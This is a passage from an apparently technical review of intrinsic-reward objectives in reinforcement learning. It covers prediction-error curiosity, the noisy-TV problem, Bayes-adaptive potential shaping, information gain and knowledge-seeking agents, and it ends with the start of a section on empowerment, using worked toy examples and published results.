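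Strict concavity doesn't ensure that rarer states give a higher reward. At α = 3 the reward is −½(1/d² − 1), which is about −2.6 for a state that receives a 0.4 share of visits and −49.5 for one that receives 0.1. The total reward still rises as the agent evens out its visits. But an agent that treats the current rewards as fixed while it updates its policy, as most learning algorithms do, would move towards the states it already visits most. This happens for every α above 1, but not at the two values that have familiar names.

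The argument from geodesics applies the least widely. Nedergaard and Morales acknowledge that it holds only if the agent can achieve every occupancy. This is true in their two-state world, where the agent can stay in a state for as long as it chooses, but not in the three-state world, where it always spends half its time in A. If the set of achievable occupancies is only convex and closed, they can still show that there is one best occupancy for each positive β and that it changes continuously with β. They leave the choice of f to experiment, and cite earlier work that got its best results by tuning an equivalent of α separately for each environment.

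Even with every question about f answered, we would know little about the order in which the agent visits states. In the three-state world, B and C are interchangeable, so every member of the family has the same best occupancy, (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The agent can achieve that occupancy on average by tossing a coin each time to choose between B and C, by alternating between them, or by choosing one at random at the start and staying with it. An observer would hardly call these the same behaviour.

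Partial observability widens the gap. Nedergaard and Morales point out that an observation is a kind of merging, so an agent that calculates its reward from observations maximises an upper bound on the reward it would calculate from the true states. This bound can be uninformative. For example, if B and C look alike, the agent calculates a reward of 1.5 bits whatever it does at A, so it has no reason to try C.

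## Rewarding prediction error

Prediction-error curiosity rewards an agent for observing things it could not predict, whereas state entropy rewards it for spreading out its visits, whether or not the places it visits still hold anything new. The agent has a model that predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. At each step, the model makes a prediction, the agent acts, and the size of the model's error becomes the reward. The agent then trains the model on what it has just observed, so the error is usually smaller the next time.

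If the model predicts probabilities, the usual measure of error is surprise, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. An outcome given probability 1 has a surprise of 0 bits, one given 1/2 has 1 bit, and one given 1/16 has 4 bits. If the model predicts a single value, the error is usually the squared distance between the prediction and the outcome.

### A reward that falls as the model learns

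Suppose B in the three-state world has a picture that never changes, and C has a fair coin that is flipped again on every visit. The model starts with the correct probability of one half for each side of the coin, but it starts with equal probabilities for sixteen possible pictures. It estimates a picture's probability by adding one to the number of times that picture has appeared, then dividing by the number of earlier visits to B plus sixteen. The reward is 4 bits on the first visit to B, 2 on the fifth, 1 on the fifteenth, and less on later visits. The reward at C is 1 bit on every visit, whichever side the coin shows.

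The best policy would be "always B" if the reward froze before the first trip, and "always C" if it froze after the fifteenth trip to B. No Markov policy on the three states is best for the whole run. The best plan is to go to B fourteen times, to either B or C on the fifteenth trip, and to C from then on.

This becomes an ordinary MDP again if the state includes everything the reward depends on, here the agent's location and its number of visits to B. The nth visit to B gives the same reward whenever it happens, so the Bellman equation holds for the enlarged state, and a deterministic policy ("go to B until you have been there fourteen times") is optimal.

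Even with the enlarged state, the convergence theorem for Q-learning doesn't apply. It requires the agent to keep revisiting every state, but the number of visits is now part of the state and never goes down. If the model is a neural network, the enlarged state also has to include all of its parameters, possibly millions. In practice, designers leave the model out of the state and let the agent learn as if the reward were fixed. The agent then estimates the reward from B using earlier visits, when the model was worse, so the estimate is usually too high.

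### What is left when the model has finished learning

If the model can represent the world and keeps training wherever the agent goes, the reward eventually settles as the model's average surprise falls to the entropy of the next observation given the current state and action, which no model could remove. Belikov equates prediction error with this entropy, which is accurate only after the model has learned all it can.

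The remaining entropy is a fixed function of state and action, so the theory for extrinsic rewards applies and some deterministic policy is optimal. In the three-state world, the entropy is 0 bits for B and 1 bit for C, so the optimal policy is always to choose C. The coin is a small noisy TV, and the agent watches it because watching is optimal. A better learning algorithm would only lead the agent to the coin sooner.

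If C has a second constant picture instead of the coin, there is no noise, so both rewards fall towards zero. Every policy then has a long-run average reward of zero and is optimal by that measure. While it learns, a discounted agent still does best by going each time to the place it has visited less, as an agent with a count-based bonus would. After that, its choice of place makes almost no difference to its return.

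A pattern that is too hard for the model has the same effect as noise. If C showed the successive digits of π and the model could not compute them, each visit would give a reward of about 3.32 bits indefinitely, even though the digits are not random.

### Curiosity in practice

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this kind of reward in a 1991 paper on implementing "curiosity and boredom" in neural controllers. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues credit him with first suggesting that a designer could create artificial curiosity by defining a special reward and leaving the rest to standard reinforcement learning.

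Predicting every pixel of a screen is wasteful, because many pixels change for reasons unrelated to the agent. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration by Self-Supervised Prediction* (2017), had the model predict learned features instead. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, describe the method's three learned parts. An encoder turns each observation into a list of features. An inverse model guesses the agent's action from the features before and after it, and training this guess teaches the encoder to keep whatever the agent can influence. A forward model predicts the next features from the current features and the action. The reward is

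(η/2) × (distance between predicted and actual next features)²

where η sets the scale. In the three-state world, the agent's actions have no effect on how the coin lands, so the encoder has no reason to record it, and C would pay nothing.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested this method on a larger scale in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), training agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020), Matusch, Ba and Hafner report that the agents performed well as measured by "coincidental task reward", the score an agent earns without being trained on it. They add that this measure suits a game like Mario, where the player moves along a single route, but may fail where many different tasks are possible.

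Their own recordings show how much the coincidence depends on the game. They trained agents on three Atari games for 100 million frames each. ICM is the method of Pathak and colleagues, and RND is a later method whose error comes from predicting features of the current observation. PPO is a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy directly, and here it learned from the game score alone. The numbers are average scores per time step.

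| Agent | Breakout | Seaquest | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.007 | 0.155 | 0.0003 |
| ICM, no score | 0.070 | 0.179 | 0.0000 |
| RND, no score | 0.079 | 0.142 | 0.216 |
| PPO, score only | 0.058 | 0.764 | 0.0003 |
| ICM plus score | 0.130 | 1.738 | 1.062 |
| RND plus score | 0.074 | 1.099 | 4.237 |

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, both curious agents scored more than the agent trained on the score, probably because a long rally breaks bricks and so leads to screens the agent hasn't seen. In Seaquest, where enemies appear at random whether or not the player scores, agents trained on curiosity alone did about as well as random play. Adding curiosity to the score helped in all three games, most of all in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare.

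### The noisy TV and the attempts to remove it

Burda and colleagues also found that prediction-error agents fail when the environment has a television that changes channels at random. Lidayan and colleagues reproduce the failure in a small environment with eight states in a row, numbered 0 to 7. The agent starts at 0, the only real reward is at 7, and each episode lasts eight steps. In states 1 and 2, the agent can also "watch TV", which puts it in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability.

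The model predicts the outcome it has seen most often. After one observation, it predicts every transition correctly except the television's, which it gets wrong half the time however long it trains. The curiosity reward is η/2 times the distance between the predicted and the actual state. With η = 4, a wrong prediction gives a reward of 2, so the reward for watching television averages 1 per step. When η was 4 or higher, an agent using Q-learning reliably ended up watching television and collected almost none of the real reward.

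Belikov says that there are "easy workarounds", such as features like those of Pathak and colleagues, which keep only what the agent can control. These features work for a coin toss that the agent doesn't influence. They are less reliable when the agent can change the channel on a television, because a change of channel is then evidence of which action the agent took. Training therefore encourages the encoder to record what is on the screen.

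Burda and colleagues responded with *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), which introduced the method labelled RND in the table. A network with fixed random weights turns the current observation into features, and a second network learns to predict them. Since these features depend only on the current observation, the second network does not have to predict the next channel. In the three-state world, it would learn the features of heads and of tails, and C would stop yielding reward.

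RND measures how familiar an observation is, so it has the same weaknesses as counting visits. Lidayan and colleagues point out that the agent would watch a television forever if it had an endless supply of new images. The agent could also neglect an unfamiliar transition between two familiar-looking states.

Other researchers kept the curiosity reward and changed how it combines with the task reward. If B in the three-state world gives a task reward of 1 and the designer adds λ times the surprise, the best policy is "always B" for λ below 1 and "always C" for λ above 1. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) reports the same effect in Atari games, where adding RND helps greatly in Montezuma's Revenge but lowers the score in James Bond. Designers usually tune λ separately for each task and keep it fixed throughout training.

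Chen and colleagues propose adding a constraint that the agent must earn as much task reward as the best policy for the task alone. Because that maximum is unknown in advance, they train a second policy on task reward only and compare the curious policy with it. The algorithm increases the weight on task reward when the curious policy earns less than the second policy, and reduces it when the curious policy earns more. They report that this matched the better of the two simpler approaches across 61 Atari games. However, the comparison depends on how well the second policy performs. If neither policy has found any task reward, both score zero, and curiosity can still lead the agent to a noisy TV.

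### Treating the learning problem as an MDP

These remedies do not explain why curiosity should help with a task. Lidayan and colleagues explain this using the Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP), which dates from work by Bellman and Robert Kalaba in 1959. The agent doesn't know which MDP it is in, but it has a prior that assigns a probability to each possible MDP. A BAMDP state includes the agent's physical state and its entire history of states, actions and rewards. After each step the agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. The expected reward and the chance of each next state are averages over the MDPs, weighted by those probabilities.

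A policy for the BAMDP specifies an action for every possible history, so it is a complete learning algorithm. The optimal policy is the algorithm that receives the most reward on average over the prior, including the reward it receives while learning.

Their example is a caterpillar on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 per step. A nearby bush has a 0.1 probability of having food, which would give 150 per step, and otherwise gives nothing. Moving between the plants subtracts 5. With γ = 0.95, eating the weed for ever has an expected discounted reward of 420. Going to the bush, tasting it, and coming back if it has no food has an expected discounted reward of 600, so the optimal algorithm explores.

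An agent that plans as if it will never learn anything new ignores this option. It compares 420 for staying on the weed with 280 for moving to the bush and remaining there whatever it finds, so it stays. Lidayan and colleagues argue that Q-learning and policy-gradient methods underestimate the value of exploring in the same way, which is why adding a bonus can improve them.

They divide the value of a BAMDP state into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the physical state would be worth if the agent had only its initial beliefs. The value of information is how much the agent's history has changed that value. For a caterpillar that has reached the bush but not yet tasted it, the value of opportunity is 637. If it finds food, the state's value rises to 3,000, so the information is worth 2,363. If it finds none, the value falls to 394, so by this definition the information is worth −243.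 That is an odd use of the term, since knowing that the bush is empty saves the caterpillar from waiting there. Prediction error is never negative, so at best it indicates that the agent has learned something, not whether what it learned raised or lowered the state's value.

A bonus helps an agent by steering it towards BAMDP states of higher value, and harms it by steering it away from them. Prediction error is a poor guide to these states when the agent faces a noisy TV, which produces large errors but no useful information. It works well when little in the environment is random and most of what the agent can learn matters for the task.

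The same reasoning applies to penalising surprise instead of rewarding it. The penalty can help a driverless car, because erratic vehicles are dangerous and the car should avoid them before its first accident. But if the penalty also covers the changing advertisements in Times Square, the car will make pointless detours around the square. In a safe environment, an agent that avoids surprise may do nothing except face a blank wall.

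### A bonus that cannot change the best way to learn

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy of an ordinary MDP unchanged, and Lidayan and colleagues extend it to the BAMDP by letting the potential φ depend on the whole history h:

bonus at step t = γφ(history up to t) − φ(history up to t − 1)

The potentials cancel as they do in an ordinary MDP, so the bonus never changes which learning algorithm is best. Conversely, any bonus that does not have this form changes the best algorithm in at least one learning problem.

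One of their experiments uses 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward, of 10. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried, and γ is 0.9. After 50 levers, pulling a new one gives a bonus of 0.9 × 51 − 50 = −4.1, while pulling an old one gives −5. The new lever's bonus is 0.9 higher, but pulling it lowers the bonus by 0.1 on every later step, and those losses also have a discounted total of 0.9.

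An agent that foresaw how its own history would change would be indifferent to the bonus, so the bonus works only because ordinary agents do not foresee this. In the experiment, a deep-learning version of Q-learning tried more levers with the bonus than without it and still settled on the one that gave extrinsic reward. When it instead received an entropy bonus for varying its last ten pulls, it alternated between that lever and others indefinitely.

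The bandit experiment tests the theorem in meta-learning, where an outer algorithm trains an agent to learn quickly across many small tasks. Each task has two arms, one that gives a reward with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.1, and the agent has ten pulls to find and use the better arm. At first the outer algorithm produced agents that switched arms too often. Lidayan and colleagues therefore set the potential to the number of times the agent had pulled the first arm that rewarded it.

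With this potential, the agents improved faster and still reached the best strategy. Agents that received the same count directly as a bonus never reached it. Sometimes the worse arm is the first to give a reward (on the first pull alone, an agent choosing at random has a 5% chance of this), and the direct bonus then rewards the agent for staying with that arm whatever happens later.

Most agents learn a policy for a single task, and the theorem for that case is weaker. It requires a potential that never falls and has an upper limit, such as the number of levers tried. Only the final potential affects the total bonus of an episode, and late in training it can hardly rise, so the best policy for the combined reward is nearly the best for the task. The guarantee holds only if the agent finds and follows that policy, and it doesn't limit how long this takes. If episodes vary in length, the designer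 also has to give the agent the remaining bonuses when an episode stops early.

Lidayan and colleagues tested this on Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley has to build up speed by first backing up the opposite slope. The car gets −1 per step until it reaches the goal or 200 steps have passed. They tried three bonuses, all based on the car's distance from the bottom of the valley:

- A direct reward of four times the distance made the car climb higher early on, but it then learned to avoid the goal. Beyond a distance of 0.25, the bonus outweighs the cost of a step, so ending the episode loses reward.
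- Ordinary potential-based shaping, with the current distance as the potential, did not change the optimum but did not help the car learn. This may be because the car loses the bonus whenever it rolls back down.
- With the greatest distance so far as the potential (smoothed over time), the car explored further and reached the goal sooner, and it did not learn to avoid it.

The theorem does not apply directly to prediction error, because prediction error can go up as well as down. Lidayan and colleagues replace it with two terms. The first is an ordinary potential equal to the error of a fixed model on the current state. The second is a history-based potential equal to the forward model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of transitions. In the eight-state world, this combination helped the agent find the real reward without getting stuck at the television.

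The fixed model was written by hand, with an error of 0 at the start, 1 in states 1 to 3, and 3 in states 4 to 7. The potential therefore rises towards the end of the row where the reward is, which makes the test favourable.

The theory also needs a task, because it measures the value of information in task reward. Without a task, information has no value, and a potential-based bonus adds up to the same total for every learning algorithm. The theory therefore doesn't cover the curious agents that trained without a score, including those in the 54 environments. Even with a task, the value of information depends on a prior over possible environments, and nobody can write one down for something like the set of all Atari games. A designer can use the framework to think about whether a bonus suits a domain, but can seldom calculate the answer.

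### Judging a reward by the success it produces

Singh and colleagues take a more experimental approach to the same problem. They separate the reward an agent learns from and its fitness, which is how the designer judges its whole lifetime, and they define the optimal reward by a search:

optimal reward = the reward function that gives the highest average fitness when the agent learns from it, over a given set of environments

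The fitness itself, paid out step by step, is one of the candidates, so the optimal reward can never do worse than it.

The first experiment by Singh and colleagues uses a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of the four corners. Fitness is the number of times the agent eats. The agent must open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the prey escapes. An open box closes with probability 0.1 per step. In one version, the agent lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes hold no food for the first 10,000. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions, each depending only on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of the boxes. For each one, they averaged the fitness of an ordinary Q-learning agent over 200 sampled environments.

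The best reward in this version gave the agent 0.5 for having just eaten if both boxes were open, and 0.3 if only one was. It gave a hungry agent −0.05 per step, but only −0.01 when a box was opening. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life, when there was no food, opening boxes, and was ready when the food arrived. It also learned to run back and forth between the two boxes, whereas an agent with the best reward based only on eating mostly waited beside one of them. Some other rewards led to even more box-opening, but less eating.

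The winning reward is a fixed function of the state, so the standard theory of optimal policies applies to it in full, even though opening boxes looks like play. The agent benefits from this reward only because it learns slowly. An agent that could work out the best policy in advance would gain nothing from extra reward for opening a box.

By this standard, whether prediction error is a good reward depends on the learner and its environment. It may work very well for a slow learner in quiet environments but very badly for the same learner in a house with a television, where the changing pictures keep producing error. Singh and colleagues did not include it in their search, which already required a lot of computation for a grid of 36 squares.

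### Comparing objectives on recorded behaviour

Testing an intrinsic objective usually means training a new agent on it. Matusch and colleagues instead recorded agents once and calculated several objectives from the recordings. They used seven agents, the six in the table above and one that never acts, in the three Atari games and a Minecraft task of collecting wood. ICM was missing from Minecraft, which left 26 pairings of agent and environment and over two billion time steps. To make the calculations manageable, they reduced every image to eight by eight pixels with four levels of brightness.

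They calculated three objectives for each recording. Input entropy is the entropy of the images the agent saw, information gain is how much the recording reveals about the environment's transitions, and empowerment here is the mutual information between each action and the next image. They compared these objectives with the task score and with similarity to human players. Similarity is the number of distinct images that both the agent and the humans saw, divided by the number that either saw.

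| | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task score |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Task score | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Matusch and colleagues conclude that intrinsic objectives may be better than task rewards for building agents that behave like human players. They also find that input entropy and information gain are almost interchangeable in these recordings, with a correlation of 0.95, while empowerment measures something different.

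Prediction error is not one of the three objectives, although they class the methods of Pathak and Burda, which reward it, under input entropy. Prediction error and input entropy can have different optima. With the coin at C, an agent that maximises the entropy of what it sees goes to C on two trips out of three, while an agent that maximises long-run prediction error goes there every time.

The agent that never acts has a large effect on the correlation between input entropy and human similarity. It sees very few images, so it has the lowest value of both in every game. With it, the correlation is 0.96 in Breakout, 0.89 in Seaquest and 0.83 in Montezuma's Revenge. Without it, the published values give 0.80, 0.62 and 0.05, and the task score's correlations with human similarity are 0.69, 0.07 and 0.96. Input entropy still correlates more strongly than the task score in Breakout and Seaquest,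 but the task score correlates far more strongly in Montezuma's Revenge, mainly because of the RND agent that also trained on the score. With six agents per game, none of these figures is reliable.

Human similarity also favours objectives that reward variety, because an agent that sees more images will usually have more of them in common with any other player. When Matusch and colleagues used another similarity measure, which accounts for how often each image occurs, its correlation with input entropy fell only to 0.77, while its correlation with task score fell from 0.67 to 0.26. They acknowledge that they don't know what instructions the human players had, and people told to explore would play differently from people told to win.

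Information gain had a correlation of 0.79 with human similarity when they counted each distinct transition once, but −0.36 when they counted every repetition. They prefer the first method because the four environments are nearly deterministic, so seeing a transition again should teach the agent nothing new.

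## Rewarding information gained about the world

An agent that seeks prediction error will watch a fair coin for ever, because it can never predict the next toss. Information gain is a reward that counts an observation only to the extent that it changes the agent's beliefs. The agent treats whatever it doesn't know about the world as an unknown quantity θ, and its belief is a probability distribution over the values θ might have. After each observation it updates this belief by Bayes' rule, and its reward is the KL divergence of the new belief from the old one:

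information gain = Σ new(θ) × log(new(θ) / old(θ))

The sum runs over all values of θ and becomes an integral if θ is continuous. Dennis Lindley proposed the measure in 1956 as a way to judge scientific experiments. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi later named it Bayesian surprise. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (2021) contrasts it with ordinary surprise, also called surprisal.

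### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Before it acts, the agent can't know how much it will learn, but it can work out the expected amount. This is the mutual information between θ and the next observation:

expected gain = entropy of the next observation − average entropy that would remain if the agent knew θ

The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about what it will see. The second is aleatoric uncertainty, the noise that no amount of data could remove. Subtracting the second from the first leaves epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's ignorance.

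Suppose a coin of unknown bias lies at C in the three-state world, and the agent tosses it on every visit. At the start, the agent considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely, so the first toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If the agent knew the bias, the entropy would be 0.72 bits on average, so the expected information gain about the bias is 0.28 bits (exactly ln 2 − ½ nats). The table compares this gain, in bits, with the gains from other observations, including a picture at B, which the agent knows is one of sixteen and never changes.

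| Observation | Expected surprise | Irreducible part | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin known to be fair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin of unknown bias, first toss | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| The same coin after 50 heads and 50 tails | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Fixed picture, first visit | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fixed picture, later visits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three coins are equally surprising, but the agent can learn only from the unknown one, and it learns most from the early tosses. After n tosses, the expected gain from the next one is roughly 1/(2n) nats.

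### The optimal Bayesian explorer

Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, worked out how an agent should act to gain as much information as possible over its lifetime. Their derivation relies on expected gains from successive observations adding up. For example, two tosses of the unknown coin have an expected gain of 0.48 bits, with 0.28 from the first toss and 0.20 from the second.

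The information gains that the agent actually receives need not sum to the total change in its belief. If the first toss is heads, it gives 0.28 bits and shifts the belief towards heads. If the second is tails, it gives 0.38 bits and shifts the belief back. The rewards sum to 0.66 bits, but the final belief is only 0.18 bits from the starting belief, closer than it was after one toss. After two heads, the rewards sum to 0.38 bits, but the belief has moved 0.62 bits. The summed rewards and the total change in belief are equal only on average, at 0.48 bits. An agent can therefore add up expected information gains when it plans, but the sum of its past rewards doesn't measure how much it now knows.

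Since expected gains add up, they satisfy a recursion much like the Bellman equation. Let q(h, a) be the expected total gain from taking action a after history h and exploring optimally from then on:

q(h, a) = expected gain from a + average over observations of [max over a′ of q(longer history, a′)]

If the agent's lifetime is fixed, it can work out how to gain the most information by planning backwards from the last step. The resulting policy is deterministic and depends on the agent's history. An agent following it will cross a region where there is little to learn to reach one where there is more.

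*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* argues that maximising information gain is intractable because mutual information doesn't add up along a path. The review shows this for the mutual information between an agent's actions and the states that follow, but information about a fixed unknown does add up. Exact planning is still impractical because there are so many possible histories. With 2 actions and 60 possible observations at each step, looking ten steps ahead means considering about 6 × 10²⁰ histories.

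Sun and colleagues therefore propose an approximation for worlds with finitely many states, where θ is the set of transition probabilities. The agent treats its current estimates of these probabilities as exact and its expected gains as fixed rewards. It solves the resulting ordinary MDP, takes one step, updates its estimates, and repeats. They prove that if random actions could eventually take the agent from any state to any other, it will try every action in every state infinitely often, and the ratio of its approximate values to the exact ones will tend to 1. The error could still be large at the start, when most of the information has yet to be gained, because their bound on it shrinks with the square of the number of times the agent has tried its least-tried action.

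They tested the approximation in a world of 60 states, with two clusters of five at the ends of a corridor of fifty. Moves were deterministic in the corridor and random within the clusters, with unknown probabilities. In a typical run of 4,000 steps, the planning agent travelled back and forth between the clusters and gained the most information, especially early on. An agent that always took the action with the highest immediate expected gain also travelled, but learned less. An agent that acted at random rarely got through the corridor.

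Q-learning, rewarded for the information it actually gained, stayed in the first cluster. Under the experiment's prior, the first step from a given corridor state yields about 4.5 bits, the second 0.27 and the third 0.10, so a learner that estimates values from past rewards soon assigns the corridor almost no value. The planning agent, however, can account for what it would learn in states it has not yet visited. The experiment is small, but it shows that a good intrinsic reward is not enough if the learning method treats it like an ordinary reward.

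An agent with an infinite lifetime may have no finite total to maximise. Each doubling of the number of tosses adds about half a bit to what the agent has learned about the coin, so the total grows without limit. Discounting makes the total finite for the coin and for any world with finitely many states and actions. It works in other worlds only if the information available, or at least its rate of growth, is bounded. Sun and colleagues show how discounting can fail otherwise, using a list of slot machines that grows extremely quickly.

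### A learner that considers every computable world

The approximation assumes that the agent can list the states of its world in advance. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, define an agent called KL-KSA that does not need this assumption. It maximises expected information gain over any countable set of possible environments, including random ones. They are most interested in the case where the set contains every environment that a computer program can simulate and the agent's starting belief is Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives more weight to shorter programs.

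They prove that this agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. Most learners can be expected to predict only the consequences of actions they usually take. An agent that always goes to B, for instance, may become perfect at predicting B and remain ignorant of C. For an information seeker, going to C has a positive expected gain as long as it can't predict what C would show and data could resolve the uncertainty. They also prove that the agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps and does not treat noise as information.

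An earlier design by Orseau, the entropy-seeking agent, maximises surprise under its current beliefs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that this is equivalent to maximising information gain if every environment under consideration is deterministic, because ignorance is then the only source of surprise. The two objectives differ in random environments, where *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes the entropy seeker as distracted by noise when it should be telling environments apart. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, puts a tile that emits random signals next to the starting point in a grid. The entropy seeker stops exploring and watches the tile, while the information seeker ignores it.

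No computer can run the universal version exactly. Its beliefs depend on what every possible program would output, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will output anything more. Over a finite horizon, a computer could find a nearly optimal policy only "in the limit", meaning that it would eventually stop revising its answer, but nobody could tell which revision was the last. KL-KSA is therefore useful mainly as a standard of comparison for agents that can be built.

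### Proofs that the reward fades

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in worlds with continuous states, the information gain from a transition tends to zero as data accumulate. They assume that the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise of constant size. They also assume that the agent's prior gives some probability to every small neighbourhood of the true function and noise level, and that statistical tests can distinguish the truth from distant alternatives. Under these assumptions, if the agent adds information gain to a task reward, the value of each policy converges to its value under the task reward alone.

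How fast this happens depends on how hard the function is to learn. For a Gaussian process, a standard prior over smooth functions, they show that the gain shrinks at the rate

n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

where n is the number of observed transitions, d is the number of dimensions of states and actions together, and α is the smoothness of the function. With α = 2, halving the gain takes 8 times as much data in two dimensions and 128 times as much in ten. The rate assumes that the agent samples passively or at random, so an agent that chooses its data well may do better.

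The theorem establishes that the reward disappears once the agent has learned the world. Because it takes the data as given, it does not establish whether an agent that follows the reward will collect the data it needs. In the three-state world, suppose each trip to B earns a task reward of 1 and the designer adds a reward equal to the information gain, in bits, from tossing the coin at C. The expected gain from a toss never exceeds 0.28 bits, so the best policy is always to go to B. The agent therefore never tosses the coin, and the expected gain at C stays at 0.28 bits.

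### How much curiosity is enough

A lower limit on the weight of information gain would prevent this, and Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, derive one. They consider an agent that runs a series of experiments, where no choice affects which experiments are available later. It picks the one that maximises

β × expected information gain − expected cost

where β is the weight on curiosity and the cost is an estimate of how far the outcome falls short of what the agent wants. (This is a form of expected free energy, which a later section covers.)

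They prove that the agent's belief converges to the truth under three conditions:

- The unknown takes discrete values, and the prior over them has a finite entropy H₀.
- On average, the wrong hypotheses predict a cost higher than the true one does by at least some amount A.
- β is at least the lowest ratio of expected cost to expected gain among the available experiments. If the best bargain is 0.2 nats for a cost of 0.1, β must be at least 0.5.

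The expected probability that the agent gives to wrong hypotheses is then at most ε after βH₀/(Aε) experiments, where β is the largest weight used and A is the smallest gap. With sixteen equally likely hypotheses, β = 0.5, A = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this takes about 280 experiments.

The bound holds because the agent can learn at most H₀ in total, on average. By the third condition, β times the expected information gain of each experiment the agent picks is at least the experiment's expected cost. By the second condition, this cost is at least A times the probability the agent still gives to wrong hypotheses. So while that probability is above zero, each experiment must, on average, use up some of the H₀.

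Despite the paper's title, the result does not cover a purely curious agent. Without costs, all hypotheses predict the same cost, so A is zero and the bound is infinite. As the agent learns, the expected gains also shrink, so the lower limit on β keeps rising unless the cost of some experiment becomes small too. A larger β makes the bound worse.

Under the same condition on β, Li and colleagues also prove an upper bound on total regret (the accumulated shortfall from the best outcome) for smooth objectives modelled by a Gaussian process. One term of the bound is the sum of the errors in the agent's estimate of cost, so if these errors don't shrink, the bound grows in proportion to the number of experiments.

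### Can a noisy TV trap an information seeker?

According to *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, an agent rewarded for gaining information can get stuck watching a television that shows only noise. A person who doesn't know it is only noise, and suspects a hidden message, will watch forever in the hope of learning something. This seems to contradict the proof by Orseau and colleagues that their agent does not treat noise as information.

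Suppose the coin at C is fair but the agent doesn't know it. The agent assigns probability one half to pure chance and one half to a hidden pattern that repeats every eight tosses, with all 256 patterns equally likely. Each of the first eight tosses has an expected gain of half a bit, so the agent is right to pay attention. From the ninth toss on, a pattern would have to repeat, but each toss of a fair coin has a one-half chance of breaking the repetition. After about ten tosses on average, the agent knows that there is no pattern, and the expected gain falls to zero.

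Allowing longer patterns delays the agent's escape but does not prevent it. The probabilities of all the patterns add up to one half, so the combined probability of patterns too long for the agent to have ruled out eventually becomes negligible. An agent with a correct Bayesian model therefore escapes even though it started out ignorant.

An agent that assigns zero probability to a coin being random keeps expecting to learn from the next toss, because whenever the tosses rule out one pattern, a longer one still fits. All of the agent's hypotheses are deterministic, so surprise and information gain coincide.

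Approximation can have the same effect. Exact beliefs are commonly replaced by an ensemble, a set of neural networks trained on the same data. Caron and colleagues show that the expected gain then equals the disagreement between the networks' predictions. For two networks predicting a coin toss, the gain is 1 bit if one gives heads a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0, and it is correctly zero if both give it 0.5. But if continued training on random tosses leaves them at 0.4 and 0.6, the computed gain is 0.03 bits, about four times the true value for a coin of initially unknown bias after a hundred tosses, and enough to keep an agent at the coin when it has little left to learn elsewhere.

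Ensemble disagreement can still be a much better signal than raw unpredictability. In a simple regression problem where the noise was strongest in the middle of the range, Caron and colleagues found that an ensemble's predictive entropy peaked in the middle, while its disagreement stayed low there because data were plentiful.

The review reaches its conclusion because it approximates information gain by the entropy of the agent's next belief state. For the unknown coin, heads and tails lead to two different beliefs, so this entropy stays near 1 bit even after a thousand tosses, when the two beliefs are almost identical. An agent that maximises this approximation therefore does face the trap, but information gain itself does not cause it.

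Even a correct model doesn't help if somebody replaces the coin at C before every visit with another of unknown bias. If θ includes the bias of each new coin, every visit has an expected gain of 0.28 bits, and the agent can collect this for ever by learning facts that are out of date by its next visit. If θ covers only the permanent features of the world, the tosses are noise and the gain is zero. The designer has to decide which unknowns are worth learning about, because the mathematics applies equally well to either choice.

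### Behaviour after the world is learned

When B has the fixed picture and C has a coin that the agent knows is fair, the first visit to B gives 4 bits of information and nothing after it gives any more, so the optimal policy is to go to B first. After that, every policy is optimal, including watching the coin for ever. A prediction-error agent in the same world would end up at C every time.

Preferences can become very weak long before the reward reaches zero. Suppose there are coins of unknown bias at both B and C, and the agent has a thousand tosses. Tossing each coin 500 times is best and gains about 7.8 bits in total. Tossing one 600 times and the other 400 gains only 0.03 bits less. An observer who saw the agent favour B by that margin could not tell whether it was exploring well, exploring slightly badly, or had some other reason to like B.

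If there is also a task reward, it determines the final behaviour, because the agent's values converge to those of the task alone. A designer may well want this, and bonuses based on the agent's own occupancy don't provide it. But an agent driven only by information gain needs a world it can't finish learning about, or its objective eventually gives every action the same value.

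## Maximising control over the future: empowerment

Empowerment measures how much influence an agent could have over its future. Unlike information gain, it need not run out once the agent has learned its world, because learning doesn't reduce that influence. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 by treating an agent's surroundings as a communication channel, with the agent's actions as the input and the state it ends up in as the output. The agent has a lot of control if someone who saw only the final state could work out which actions led to it, and none if the state would have been the same whatever the agent did.

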